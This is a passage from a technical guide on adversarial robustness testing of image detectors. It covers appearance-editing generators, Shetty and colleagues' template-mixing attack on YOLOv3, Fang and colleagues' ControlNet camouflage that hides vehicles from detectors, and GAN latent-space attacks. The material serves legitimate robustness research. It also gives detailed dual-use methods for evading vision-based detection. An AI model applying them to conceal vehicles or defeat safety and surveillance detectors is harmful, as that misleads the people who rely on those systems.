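Lₐ stops the appearance codes from changing when the object moves or takes another object's shape. Lₚ makes the part map move with the object. Without Lₚ, "part 3" could mean the top left corner of the crop instead of a headlight.

The published losses leave two gaps that a tester should check. First, none of the synthesizer's losses compares an object's part map before and after a colour change, whereas Lorenz's model takes its shape from a recoloured copy. The swap discourages leakage only indirectly, because Vₓᵧ would no longer match Vₓ if Ω_y carried y's colour into the hybrid. Second, no loss compares the hybrid's outline with that of y. The decoder learns to follow part maps from the other losses, but nothing measures whether it still does so when the appearance comes from a different object.

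The synthesizer doesn't separate paint from light either. Both affect a part's pixels, so both end up in the part's code. Applying the code of a blue car photographed at dusk may make another car darker as well as bluer. If a detector then misses that car, it may have failed because of the lighting.

### Why Gaussian parts fail on buses and bicycles

A blob records only a part's centre and spread, which very different shapes can share. A bicycle tyre, for example, is roughly a thin ring of radius r. Its centre is the hub, where there is no tyre, and its covariance is r²/2 in every direction. Under Lorenz's formula, the blob is strongest at the hub, where its value is 1, and falls to 1/(1 + 2), or one third, at the tyre. A solid disc with a radius of 1.41r has the same centre and covariance, so the decoder receives the same blob for both.

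An ellipse describes the side of a bus poorly because it has no corners or straight edges and can't show where the windows are. The decoder has to fill in these details without that information or take them from the appearance codes. If it uses the codes, changing the appearance also changes the shape.

Shetty and colleagues tested this by training a second model that differed only in its Gaussian bottleneck. Its images were much worse, especially for buses and dogs, and it blurred details that the binary masks preserved. They show only example images and report no score for shape preservation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Segmentation through Disentangling Appearance and Shape*, add that elliptical parts work badly when an object fills most of the image, as faces often do, because ellipses can't cover it completely.

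The drawback of binary masks is that they can hold far more information than blobs. Fifteen blobs hold 75 numbers, while naming one of 15 parts at each of 4,096 positions takes up to about 16,000 bits. That is only 4% of the 393,000 bits in an uncompressed 128-by-128 crop, but it's enough to hide a rough description of the object's colours.

### Separation by construction in a 3D renderer

A 3D renderer avoids the leakage problem because it stores the properties separately. A mesh of small triangles defines the shape, the texture is a flat image wrapped around the mesh, and the lights and camera have their own settings. Editing the texture can't change the shape, and the tester can hold the lighting constant, which the synthesizer doesn't allow.

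A differentiable renderer also calculates how each pixel would change with each of these settings. If J is the target model's loss, I the rendered image and t the texture, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂t = (∂J/∂I)(∂I/∂t).

The attack can use this gradient to find a texture that makes the model fail. The same method works for the mesh or the lights. Hull and colleagues surveyed 28 works and counted 15 that attack textures, 7 that attack geometry, 5 that attack pose, 2 that attack lighting and 1 that attacks the camera. They attribute the small number of lighting attacks to a lack of tools for realistically controlling light across a whole scene.

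The main drawback is the need for 3D data. A tester needs a mesh for every object and a scene to put it in. Several vehicle attacks in the survey use a single car model, such as an Audi e-Tron or a Tesla Model 3. Newer methods build the 3D model from photographs. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores a scene in a neural network that gives the colour and density at each point, and 3D Gaussian splatting stores it as many small translucent blobs. One attack in the survey sampled 100 images of each object to train its NeRFs. In their basic forms, both methods store colours as the camera recorded them, including light and shadow, so the tester loses part of the separation that a mesh provides.

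Differentiable renderers such as PyTorch3D often lack the features of a full simulator, so researchers sometimes optimise an object in one program and test it in another, such as Blender or Unity. Even when shape and appearance are separate, an attack that can change every point of a texture may produce coloured noise instead of a realistic surface. Many of the surveyed works therefore penalise differences between neighbouring points to keep the texture smooth.

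### Controlling a diffusion model

Diffusion models can produce a much wider range of objects and scenes than a synthesizer trained on COCO crops, but a text prompt gives poor control over shape. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which adds an image as a second input. This control image can show depth, edges, a human pose or a segmentation map, which marks the region each object covers.

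ControlNet keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a copy of its encoder to read the control image. For a block F with fixed weights Θ, an input x and a control signal c, the new output is

y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ_c ) ),

where Θ_c are the weights of the trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights all start at zero. At first the added term is therefore zero and the model produces the same images as before, so random new weights can't damage it. During training, Zhang and colleagues replace half of the text prompts with empty ones, so that the model learns to recognise the content of the control image itself. It then learns to follow that image quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps. The method worked with fewer than 50,000 training images and with more than a million, and it needed only about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than training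 the diffusion model without it.

How well this separates shape from appearance depends on the control image. A depth map records distance, so it leaves out paint. An edge detector responds to any sharp change in brightness, including the border of a painted stripe, so an edge map can carry part of the old appearance into the new picture. ControlNet also leaves appearance to the prompt and the random starting noise, so a prompt for "a purple van" may change the road too.

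Lin, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Ctrl-X*, control both properties with images and need no training. The tester supplies a structure image and an appearance image. At each denoising step, the method adds the matching amount of noise to both and runs them through the diffusion model. It copies features and attention maps, which record how regions of an image relate to one another, from the structure image into the picture under construction. It then matches each region of that picture to similar regions of the appearance image, and computes the mean M and standard deviation S of the features there. The update is

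h ← S ⊙ h + M,

where ⊙ multiplies position by position. Like the synthesizer's normalisation layers, this rescales and shifts the features differently at each place, but the model finds the matching regions itself and needs no part map.

Lin and his co-authors tested Ctrl-X on 256 pairs of images. They measured structure by the distance between features of the structure image and the output, and appearance by the similarity between the appearance image and the output. On natural images, Ctrl-X had a structure distance of 0.057 and an appearance similarity of 0.686. ControlNet combined with IP-Adapter, a trained module that takes appearance from an image, was worse on both, at 0.068 and 0.656. Ctrl-X was slower, taking 10.9 seconds per image on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 6.2 for the combination.

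Neither score is enough to show whether the separation is clean. Splicing ViT Features, which was trained directly on those measures, did best on both, at 0.030 and 0.907, but its outputs were often blurry. Lin and colleagues also report that settings that preserve more structure transfer less appearance. When they switched off the appearance step, the structure image's colours came through strongly. Their method can also miss the intended appearance when the object in the appearance image is small.

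Later work tries to reduce this conflict. *RichControl* (2025), another training-free method, aims to preserve both structure and appearance. Many newer image generators are diffusion transformers, in which every region of the image can influence every other. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A training-free framework for high-fidelity appearance transfer via diffusion transformers* that simply inserting a local appearance into such a model can disrupt the structure of the whole scene. Their method first recovers a detailed internal representation of the source image, including its lighting and fine texture, then uses geometric information to guide the transfer.

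*DAGS* (2026) argues that structure and colour compete when they share a single control input, so it gives each its own small encoder. The encoders steer a fixed diffusion transformer with four billion parameters and add fewer than ten million. Their inputs are a rough, noisy image and maps of the scene's surfaces, both from a 3D renderer. This combines the renderer's separate controls with the diffusion model's realism, but the tester again needs a 3D scene.

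### Checking the separation before an attack

The most direct check is to apply the appearance of many other objects to one part map or structure image. The tester then uses a separate segmentation model to outline the object in each result, and measures how much each outline overlaps the original. The mask from the synthesizer's own decoder is less reliable for this, because the decoder can make the same mistake in the mask as in the picture. Unusual colours may also cause segmentation errors, so a person should look at the images with the least overlap.

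Lorenz and colleagues used a version of this test on fashion photographs. They kept a person's pose, replaced their appearance with someone else's, and checked whether a pose estimator still found the body's keypoints, such as elbows and knees, in the right places. It placed 85.6% of them correctly to within 2.5% of the image's diagonal, or about 9 pixels in a 256-by-256 image. They also kept the appearance and changed the pose, then had a person-recognition model identify the source of the appearance. Its first guess was right 89.4% of the time.

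A tester can't rely on such figures from another set-up. Braun, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery by Unsupervised Disentanglement*, repeated the keypoint test and measured only 14.5% for Lorenz's model, compared with 41.6% for their own. VU-Net, an older method that learns from labelled poses, scored 95.2% in Lorenz's test and 31.6% in Braun's. The large falls for both Lorenz's model and VU-Net suggest that the test accounts for much of the difference. Braun et al. retrained Lorenz's model with 25 parts on 128-by-128 images, while the original used 16 parts and 256-by-256 images.

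Colour can also leak through the part map. Liu and colleagues warn that a map can hold enough appearance information for the decoder to rebuild the original image from it. To prevent this, they average the appearance features over each part and spread the averages over another image's map, much as the synthesizer does. Braun and colleagues describe another leak, in which the model sorts parts by colour, so that "part 3" covers everything blue. They train a classifier to tell matching pairs of shape and appearance codes from shuffled ones, and penalise the shape encoder when the classifier succeeds.

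A tester can check whether colour leaks into the part map by changing an object's hue and encoding it again. The most likely part at each position should stay the same. Another method is to train a small classifier to guess an object's colour from its part map alone, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common colour. The comparison should be within one class, and even there some success is harmless, since a fire engine's shape is a fair clue that it is red. Colour leaking into the part map mainly limits the search, because the old colour keeps reappearing. Shape leaking into the appearance codes is worse for diagnosis, because a failure that seems to come from colour may come from a change in the object's outline.

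Interpolation tests how well the decoder handles codes that lie between those of real objects. The tester mixes the codes of two objects as (1 − t)Vₓ + tV_y, raises t from 0 to 1 in small steps and inspects the decoded images. The colours should change gradually while the outline stays still. Ghosted edges, or a sudden jump from one object to the other, mean that the decoder handles intermediate codes badly. This matters because the attack by Shetty and his co-authors searches among weighted averages of real objects' codes.

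The last check is to reconstruct each object with its own codes and measure the error separately for every class. COCO contains far more people than toasters, so an overall average can hide a class that the generator reconstructs poorly. Shetty and colleagues give no error per class. The tester should also run the target model on these unedited reconstructions. If a detector finds 90% of the bicycles in the photographs but only 70% in the reconstructions, the generator has lowered detection by 20 percentage points before any attack. The reconstructions can later serve as the synthesis control, which separates the effect of an attack from the effect of the generator's flaws.

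### Choosing a route

All four routes below can supply images to a black-box target model. A gradient search also needs white-box access to the target model and a generator that passes gradients back to the appearance settings.

| Route | Data | Access to the generator | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-based synthesizer | Many cropped objects with outlines, in the classes under test | The tester trains it | Gradient searches over many everyday classes at low resolution |
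| 3D renderer | A mesh and texture for each object, or enough photographs to reconstruct it, plus a scene | A differentiable renderer for gradient searches; any renderer for manual tests | A few known objects, with exact control of light and viewpoint |
| ControlNet | A depth map or other control image; training pairs only for a new kind of control | The diffusion model's weights | New appearances that a prompt can describe |
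| Ctrl-X | One structure image and one appearance image | The diffusion model's weights and internal features; no training | Quick trials on large objects, with a photograph as the source of appearance |

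## Optimising an object's appearance until a detector fails

A part-based synthesizer can repaint an object in a photograph without changing its outline. Shetty and colleagues used theirs to search for appearances that made YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, miss or mislabel the object. Shetty (2021), in *Adversarial content manipulation for analyzing and improving model robustness*, calls this a model-targeted test because the target model's gradients guide every change. In a model-agnostic test, people choose the changes beforehand, such as removing irrelevant objects from a scene, without considering which model they will test.

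### The search loop

For each object, the search works as follows:

1. Choose an object at random from those that measure at least 32 pixels and fill no more than 30% of the image.
2. Erase everything inside the object's annotated box and fill the hole with an inpainting network, which invents plausible background. The result is a canvas, C₋ₓ.
3. Encode the object's shape as a part map, Ωₓ.
4. Sample n guiding templates, which are real objects of the same class, and encode the appearance of each of their parts.
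5. Mix the templates' appearance codes, separately for each part.
6. Decode the part map and the mixed codes into a new object.
7. Scale the new object to the original box and paste it onto the canvas.
8. Run the detector on the composed image and compute its loss.
9. Send the gradient of the loss back through the decoder to the mixing weights, adjust them, and return to step 5.

The detector and the synthesizer stay as they are throughout, and only the mixing weights change.

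In step 2, the inpainting network erases the whole box, so it also redraws background such as the fence behind a cow or the strip of road under a car. A synthesis control should therefore paste the object's plain reconstruction onto the same inpainted background. If the control uses the original photograph as its background, the tester will blame the attack for errors that the inpainting caused.

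The upper size limit also keeps the synthesizer's low resolution from showing too much. The COCO detector takes 416 by 416 pixel images. A square object that fills 30% of one is about 228 pixels wide, so the tester already has to enlarge the synthesizer's 128-pixel output by a factor of 1.8.

### The mixed code and the objective

Let V_jk be the appearance code for part k of template j, and let a_jk be a number that the search can adjust freely. A softmax turns these numbers into mixing weights:

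α_jk = exp(a_jk) / Σₗ exp(a_lk).

The new code for part k is the weighted average

V*_k = Σⱼ α_jk V_jk,

and the search tries to solve

max over all a_jk of L_det( O( C₋ₓ + G(Ωₓ, V*) ) ).

Here G is the decoder, the plus sign stands for pasting, O is the detector, and L_det is the detector's loss against the true labels.

The weights for each part are positive and sum to one, so the new code always lies in the convex hull of the templates' codes, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. PGD has to project the image back into the allowed set after each step, but this search needs no projection because the softmax keeps the code inside the hull.

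Each part has its own weights, so a bus can take most of its front from a red template and most of its side from a white one. With 15 parts and three templates, the search adjusts 45 numbers, compared with 3,840 if it adjusted the codes directly.

*SemanticAdv* (2019) similarly limits its search, using only two images. An editing model first copies the source image with one property changed. The attack then interpolates between the two images' feature maps, so the result resembles both.

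### Why a free search produces unrealistic images

The simplest attack adjusts the object's own appearance codes until the detector fails. Shetty and colleagues found that this often moved the codes into regions where the synthesizer produced unrealistic images. The decoder learned to generate images from the codes of real objects, which probably occupy a small part of the space of possible codes, and its training does not determine what it produces elsewhere. A smeared or broken image can fool the detector as well as a realistic one, so a search that only raises the detector's loss does not rule out broken images.

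Limiting the change in each number of the code doesn't solve the problem. Shetty and his co-authors tried a free search with an L∞ limit on the codes, and the images still often looked unrealistic. Much as with pixels, small changes add up. If each of 3,840 numbers moves by a small amount δ, the code as a whole moves by √3,840 × δ, or about 62δ, possibly in a direction in which no real object lies. A search within the hull can only move towards the codes of other real objects.

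Another option is to replace the object with whichever template raises the detector's loss most, without any mixing. This often fools the detector, but the replacement may not fit the scene because it keeps the template's pose. For example, a horse photographed from the front could replace one galloping past.

### A worked example with three templates

Real codes have 256 numbers per part, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If three templates have the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for the same part, equal starting weights of one third give a mixed code of (0.67, 0.67).

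For one part, write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed code V*. The chain rule gives the gradient for each adjustable number as

∂L/∂aⱼ = αⱼ (g·Vⱼ − g·V*).

A template therefore gains weight if, judging by the local slope, moving from the current mixture all the way to its code would raise the loss. Suppose the loss rises with the first number of the code and does not depend on the second, so g = (1, 0). The three gradients are then 0.11, −0.22 and 0.11, with signs (+, −, +).

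Shetty and colleagues use only the signs and move every aⱼ by a fixed step of 0.5. Starting from zero, the three numbers become 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 1.65, 0.61 and 1.65, which add up to 3.90, and dividing by this sum gives the new weights. In this example the signs stay the same at every step:

| Steps taken | Weights | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.67, 0.67) |
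| 1 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | (0.84, 0.58) |
| 3 | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | (0.98, 0.51) |
| 10 | 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 | (1.00, 0.50) |

The three codes are the corners of a triangle, and the search ends halfway along one side. It cannot leave the triangle, so it can never reach (0, 0) or (2, 0.5), even if the detector would fail badly there. Most of the movement happens in the first three steps, so ten steps of this size are enough to cross the triangle.

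### Why these settings

Shetty and colleagues chose signed steps because the detector's confidence is often close to 100% at the start, which makes the gradients tiny. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the object score has size 0.5 at 50% confidence but 0.001 at 99.9%. An ordinary gradient step at 99.9% would therefore hardly change the weights, while a signed step has the same size at both confidence levels.

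However, a signed search cannot settle on a precise mixture. With two templates, one step takes the weights from 50–50 to 73–27. If the best mixture is 60–40, the search jumps back and forth over it. The attack therefore runs for ten steps and keeps the configuration with the highest loss, even if it wasn't the last.

Ten steps take little computation. Shetty and colleagues cite an earlier attack that distorted an image's colours and needed about 200 trials to fool a small CIFAR-10 classifier half the time. That attack didn't use a generator's gradients, so the comparison mostly shows how much a tester gains from white-box access.

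Their published traces show how quickly the detector's answers can change. Its confidence in a bird falls from 0.91 on the reconstructed image to 0.79 by step 4. By step 6 it labels the bird a dog, and by step 8 it also finds a frisbee, apparently because of a yellow circle on the bird's body. A ball gradually blends into the background, and by step 8 the detector no longer finds it. The detector labels one dog a cow at step 4 and a cake at step 6. A tester who wants the mildest change that causes a failure could stop at step 4 in that case, while the rule of keeping the image with the highest loss favours more extreme images.

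Step 0 in these traces is a reconstruction of the original object, which suggests that the object's own code was among the templates or close to their starting mixture. Including it is sensible either way. If the object's own value of a starts 4 higher than those of three other templates, it has about 95% of the weight, and the attack starts close to the synthesis control. The other values can reach the object's own in four steps if every step lowers its value and raises theirs.

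Shetty and his co-authors leave box position out of the detector's loss, because appearance doesn't directly affect it and including it often made the search unstable. That leaves the object and class terms:

L_det = λ L_obj + (1 − λ) L_cls.

The search optimises only for missed objects when λ = 1 and only for wrong class labels when λ = 0.

The right balance depends on the classes. BDD100k, a set of street scenes photographed from cars in the United States, has ten classes, most of them easy to tell apart. With λ = 0.5, the attack often made drastic, unrealistic changes to push an object into another class. With λ = 1, it produced more realistic objects. The evidence for this is partly indirect, since it includes the higher scores of detectors fine-tuned on the λ = 1 images. Still, it makes sense that getting a car classified as a traffic light takes stranger changes to its appearance than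 making it hard to see against the road.

The choice of templates can also target the detector's weaknesses. One version chooses each template with a probability inversely proportional to the detector's confidence in it, so a car detected with 30% confidence is three times as likely to become a template as one detected with 90%.

### Moving the object and editing a second one

The same search can change an object's position and size. Before pasting the object, the program shifts and scales it by adjustable amounts. Gradients pass back through the paste to these amounts, so the search can optimise them together with the mixing weights.

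Moving objects makes the attack stronger but harder to interpret. A moved object can partly cover its neighbour, and the detector may then miss an object whose appearance the search never changed. If it misses a dog because a person is covering it, the tester learns little about how the detector handles unusual colours. Moving objects can also put them in places where they don't belong, which matters most in structured scenes. On BDD100k, the images with objects left in place were more useful for training. A tester interested in appearance should therefore keep positions fixed and test movement separately.

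Shetty and his co-authors also edit two objects in the same image and optimise them jointly. If the image has only one suitable object, the program adds a second in a spot that doesn't overlap any other object. On Pascal VOC, an older collection of photographs that often show a single object, this step added too many out-of-context objects. A tester should record which failures involve an added object, because those failures come from a changed scene as well as a changed appearance.

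### What the hull does not guarantee

The corners of the hull are codes of real objects, but a point between them may not correspond to any real object. For example, a code halfway between a striped shirt and a checked one may decode into a blur. Mixing each part separately also creates combinations that exist but are rare, such as a car whose bonnet, doors and roof all have different colours.

Staying within the hull doesn't guarantee that the label remains correct either. COCO has separate classes for apples and oranges. If the templates include red and yellow apples, a mixture may produce an orange-coloured apple, which people could easily mistake for an orange at low resolution. In the human study by Shetty and colleagues, people accepted the original label for 93% of the edited objects, so the limit works well, but the tester still needs people to check the images.

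Rare appearances cause the opposite problem, because the search covers only appearances that a mixture of its templates can produce. If all the templates are white, grey or black cars, the detector could fail on every yellow car and the search would miss it. If 2% of the cars in a collection are yellow, a random draw of ten templates has only an 18% chance of including at least one yellow car (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). With 35 templates, the chance is about one half.

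Surviving the attack shows only that an object withstood one set of templates and ten steps of search. Repeating the search with fresh templates, or choosing templates by hand to cover known rare colours, gives a better test. The tester should report the number of templates and draws along with the result, as one reports ε and the number of restarts for a pixel-norm attack.

### Training a ControlNet to make the attack

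This optimisation has to start again for every object. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a generator to produce the attack directly. It fine-tunes ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a control image, to repaint vehicles so that a chosen detector misses them. The work, funded by the US Army's DEVCOM research laboratory, aims to produce camouflage that deceives a detector and looks natural to people, so it is closer to security research than to ordinary testing.

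A common way to camouflage a whole vehicle is to optimise the texture of a 3D model. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) still does this, using one mesh in the CARLA driving simulator and attacking several detectors at once. In *CNCA* (2024), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues argue that optimising such textures pixel by pixel produces conspicuous patterns, so they generate theirs with a diffusion model. Fang and his co-authors edit real photographs, so they need no 3D scene.

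Each vehicle has a reference region whose appearance it should imitate. The image-level strategy uses a band of pixels around the vehicle. A moving vehicle would need constant repainting to match its immediate surroundings, so the scene-level strategy uses something typical of the whole scene. Multimodal language models sort the photographs into scene types and help to choose a matching concept, such as grass for a rural scene or water for a lake. A diffusion model then generates a picture of that concept, and a segmentation model cuts out the relevant region.

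ControlNet receives the reference region, the vehicle's mask and the vehicle's lightness. The lightness is the L channel of the LAB colour space, which stores colour separately in channels A and B. The image-level version also receives the background.

During training, the method needs a finished image to show to the detector, but running the whole denoising process each time would be slow. It therefore estimates the result in one step:

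ẑ₀ = ( z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, c) ) / √ᾱ_t.

Here z_t is the noisy latent code, c stands for the control inputs, ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, and ᾱ_t sets how much of the original signal remains. The formula subtracts the estimated noise and scales up what is left. A decoder turns ẑ₀ into an image x̂.

### What each loss does, and why training has two stages

The first stage teaches the ControlNet to repaint vehicles without attacking anything. It uses the loss

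L_stage 1 = L_struct + α L_style + β L_back.

The structure loss is the average squared difference in lightness between the original vehicle x and the repainted one:

L_struct = ‖ m ⊙ (L(x) − L(x̂)) ‖² / Σm,

where m is the vehicle's mask. It preserves windows, wheels and edges, because these show up as differences in lightness. When Fang and colleagues removed it, the vehicles became badly distorted.

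The style loss averages a neural network's features over the vehicle and over the reference region, then compares the two averages. The regions can therefore have different shapes and come from different photographs. Without the style loss, the generator tended to give all vehicles a similar, unnatural look. L_back penalises changes to the background and applies only to the image-level strategy, where it helps the vehicle match its surroundings.

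The second stage adds the attack:

L_stage 2 = L_stage 1 + λ L_adv + γ L_colour.

For L_adv, the program pastes the generated vehicle into the original photograph and trains the ControlNet to make the detector label the vehicle as background. This λ weights the attack against the other losses and is unrelated to Shetty and colleagues' λ. The colour loss compares the A and B channels with those in the output of a frozen copy of the first-stage model. Fang and his co-authors added it because the attack otherwise shifted the vehicles' colours while the style loss hardly changed.

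Training in a single stage with all the losses worked less well. Early in training, the one-step estimate often contains no vehicle at the right place. The detector finds nothing there, so the adversarial loss is already low and gives a misleading training signal. The first stage solves this by training the model to generate the vehicle reliably before the attack starts.

Training the scene-level version on COCO took 12,000 iterations for the first stage and 15,000 for the second. The trained model takes about 7 to 8 seconds per image on one graphics processor. Two earlier attacks that also copy a reference style, AdvCAM and Diff-PGD, run 1,000 optimisation steps on each image, which takes about 22 seconds for AdvCAM and 32 to 34 for Diff-PGD. The second stage has to be retrained for each new detector, so the speed advantage depends on testing many images against the same detector. The search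 by Shetty and colleagues needs no retraining when the detector changes.

The two methods also limit the attack differently. Mixing weights keep the code inside the hull, even when leaving it would raise the detector's loss. The losses for structure, style and colour only penalise unrealistic images, so a large enough gain in L_adv can outweigh them. Fang et al. therefore usually give those losses larger coefficients than the attack loss.

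### Results on COCO and LINZ

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 400 COCO photographs containing vehicles and 728 small aerial images of Selwyn, New Zealand, from the LINZ collection. They attacked two detectors, Faster R-CNN (2015) and ViTDet (2022). The table gives AP50, the average precision at 50% box overlap, in per cent, with the image-level result first in each pair and the scene-level result second.

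| Test set and detector | Unaltered | Better of AdvCAM and Diff-PGD | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 61.1 / 64.6 | 67.2 / 65.1 | 15.0 / 16.6 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 68.5 / 68.3 | 73.6 / 72.1 | 19.2 / 12.5 |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 73.2 / 66.4 | 92.4 / 77.2 | 18.3 / 27.5 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8 | 62.3 / 59.6 | 85.2 / 52.9 | 13.7 / 11.1 |

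The decrease in AP50 of "more than 38%" given in the abstract matches the smallest lead over the rival methods, 66.4 − 27.5 = 38.9 percentage points. Compared with unaltered photographs, AP50 fell by at least 69 points in every case.

The first-stage column gives the part of the fall that occurs without any attack. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, image-level repainting alone accounted for 18.4 of the 70.6 points lost. For ViTDet on LINZ, scene-level repainting accounted for 44.9 of 86.7 points and lowered AP50 more than either rival attack did. A synthesis control would show how much of this first-stage fall comes from flaws in the generated images.

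On COCO, the camouflaged vehicles also kept more of their structure than those from the other two methods. Their structural similarity to the originals was about 0.84 to 0.85 (1 means identical), compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for the other methods. On LINZ, all three methods scored about 0.96 to 0.97.

The comparison with pixel noise is less convincing. TOG, an attack that adds noise to the vehicle, lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO only from 85.6% to 72.5% with a perturbation limit of 100/255. If that is an L∞ limit, it is more than 12 times the usual 8/255, and such a small drop suggests that the version of TOG tested was weak.

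Some of the new attack's strength may also come from fine patterns instead of visible repainting. For the image-level strategy, denoising the camouflaged COCO images raised ViTDet's AP50 from 19.2% to 36.4%. Most of the drop in AP50 remained, but denoising should have reversed less of it if the attack relied only on visible repainting. The attack on COCO was weaker with a newer diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, which left ViTDet with a scene-level AP50 of 29.7% instead of 12.5%.

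### Transfer to other models and to physical objects

Camouflage trained against one detector also worked on models not used in the attack. When Fang and colleagues trained it against Faster R-CNN on COCO, AP50 fell from 91.4% to 40.0% for ViTDet, from 88.3% to 30.2% for YOLOv5 and from 90.7% to 39.0% for YOLOv8. Across both test sets, the smallest fall on an unseen detector was 47.1 points. They also asked multimodal language models whether the images contained a vehicle, and accuracy on COCO fell from 87.5% to about 32%.

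Such broad transfer suggests that the images are hard for vision models in general. It could also mean that some vehicles have become hard for anyone to see, since the method paints boats to look like water.

The researchers ran a small test of whether scene-level camouflage works in more than one place. They took ten vehicles, two from each of five scene types, and pasted each into five new backgrounds, with changes in weather and season. Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 99.5% for the original vehicles and 38.2% for the camouflaged ones.

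They also projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed them. The attack succeeded in all 15 cases, but the definition of success was generous. A detection counted only if its confidence exceeded 0.948 on LINZ or 0.806 on COCO, the thresholds that had worked best on ordinary images. Some camouflaged vehicles had confidences of up to about 0.55 on LINZ and 0.71 on COCO, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might still have found them.

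Using lightness as a stand-in for shape also limits the method. Lightness depends on paint, shadow and material, so the structure loss penalises turning a white van dark green even though its shape would stay the same. It also tends to preserve painted stripes as if they were part of the body. The image-level strategy has a further problem with photographs taken from the ground, where pixels next to a vehicle can belong to something far behind it.

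### What people judged

In the main human study, participants chose which of three methods made the vehicle look most like its reference region. They chose the new method in 53.1% of image-level cases, Diff-PGD in 36.5% and AdvCAM in 10.4%. For the scene-level strategy, the figures were 85.3%, 11.7% and 3.0%. On LINZ, the image-level version did about as well as Diff-PGD.

In a second study, participants chose which edited vehicle looked most natural in its scene. They chose the full method's vehicle 71.4% of the time on LINZ and 94.6% on COCO, but the alternatives came from versions of the same method with one component missing or a single training stage.

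The main study's instructions included a copy of the photograph with a box around the vehicle, so participants knew where to look. Neither study asked people to find or name the vehicle unaided. The ratings therefore support the claim that the camouflage matches its surroundings, but they don't establish label validity. Before counting these images as detector failures, a tester would have to show them to people without the box and keep only those in which people still see the vehicle.

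## Searching the latent space of a GAN or diffusion model

Most image generators have no part map or separate appearance codes. A tester can still search one by changing its latent code, its weights or its denoising steps, but nothing in the generator's structure keeps the object's shape or class fixed, so the tester needs another way to keep the images realistic and in the right class.

### Searching from scratch

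Song and colleagues search an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator g(z, y) makes an image from a random code z and a class label y. A second classifier c, trained alongside it, learns to name the class of both real and generated images. To find a picture of a 3 that the target model f labels 8, the search draws a random code z⁰, tells the generator to make a 3, and adjusts z to minimise

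L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

The three terms are:

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)), which falls as the target model becomes more confident in the wrong class.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which penalises codes far from the random start, where m is the number of values in the code.
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)), which falls as the second classifier becomes more confident in the intended class.

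L₁ penalizes only movement beyond ε. If ε is 0.1, a value that has moved by 0.08 adds nothing to the sum, while one that has moved by 0.3 adds 0.2. Song and colleagues include this term for variety, because without it the search might end at the same image of a 3 from every starting point. The term also keeps z close to the kind of code the generator received in training.

L₂ is meant to preserve the image's intended label, but it helps only if c and f make different mistakes. Song and colleagues suppose that the two are fairly independent, but both are neural networks trained on similar images, so c may also misjudge a malformed digit.

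If the target model's score depends roughly linearly on the latent code z, small changes to many values of z can add up, as they do with pixels.

A second version of the attack adds a little noise to the generated image:

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

The search adjusts τ, which has one entry per pixel value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise never exceeds ε_attack. The problem that PGD solves under an L∞ limit is a special case of this version. In that case, a lookup table replaces the GAN, so z is an index and g(z, y) returns the z-th test photograph of class y. Letting λ₁ go to infinity keeps z at its starting point, and setting λ₂ to zero removes the second classifier. Only τ can still change, so the search is for a change to one real photograph, of at most ε_attack per pixel value, that makes the target model fail. PGD enforces this limit by projection instead of tanh.

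Adding noise had mixed effects on success against adversarially trained models. Song and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model gives the wrong answer and most people see the intended class. Noise raised the success rate from 84.2% to 91.6% on photographs of house numbers, but lowered it from 91.1% to 86.7% on faces. Noise had a larger effect on transfer to other models. On digits generated to fool another network, whose intended class people had confirmed, an ordinary ResNet was 92.7% accurate without noise but only 73.8% accurate with noise of up to 0.3. Much of the transfer therefore came from the pixel changes rather than the search over codes.

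The search fails when the generator produces an image that doesn't belong to the class it was conditioned on. In tests on two certified classifiers, people accepted only 48% and 57% of the images meant to be a 1, compared with at least 80% for every other digit. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so the search probably can't change much before the image stops looking like a 1.

### Training the generator against the target

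Song's search leaves the generator unchanged, so a developer can retrain the target model on the images it finds until the search runs out of failures. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, respond by changing the generator's weights. They add an attack term to the usual GAN loss:

l_attack = f(x̂)_y − max over c ≠ y of f(x̂)_c.

Here x̂ is the generated image, y is the class the generator should draw, and f(x̂)_c is the target model's score for class c. The term is positive while the target model classifies the image correctly and negative once it misclassifies it.

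Simply adding the two losses ruined the training. Dunn and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and found that it moved towards −1 as training went on. For random directions, its size would rarely exceed 0.001. The two losses were thus pulling the weights in nearly opposite directions, and a step that made the images more adversarial tended to make them less realistic. Dunn and colleagues made three changes:

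- They first trained the GAN only to produce realistic images, and introduced the attack afterwards. This greatly reduced the conflict.
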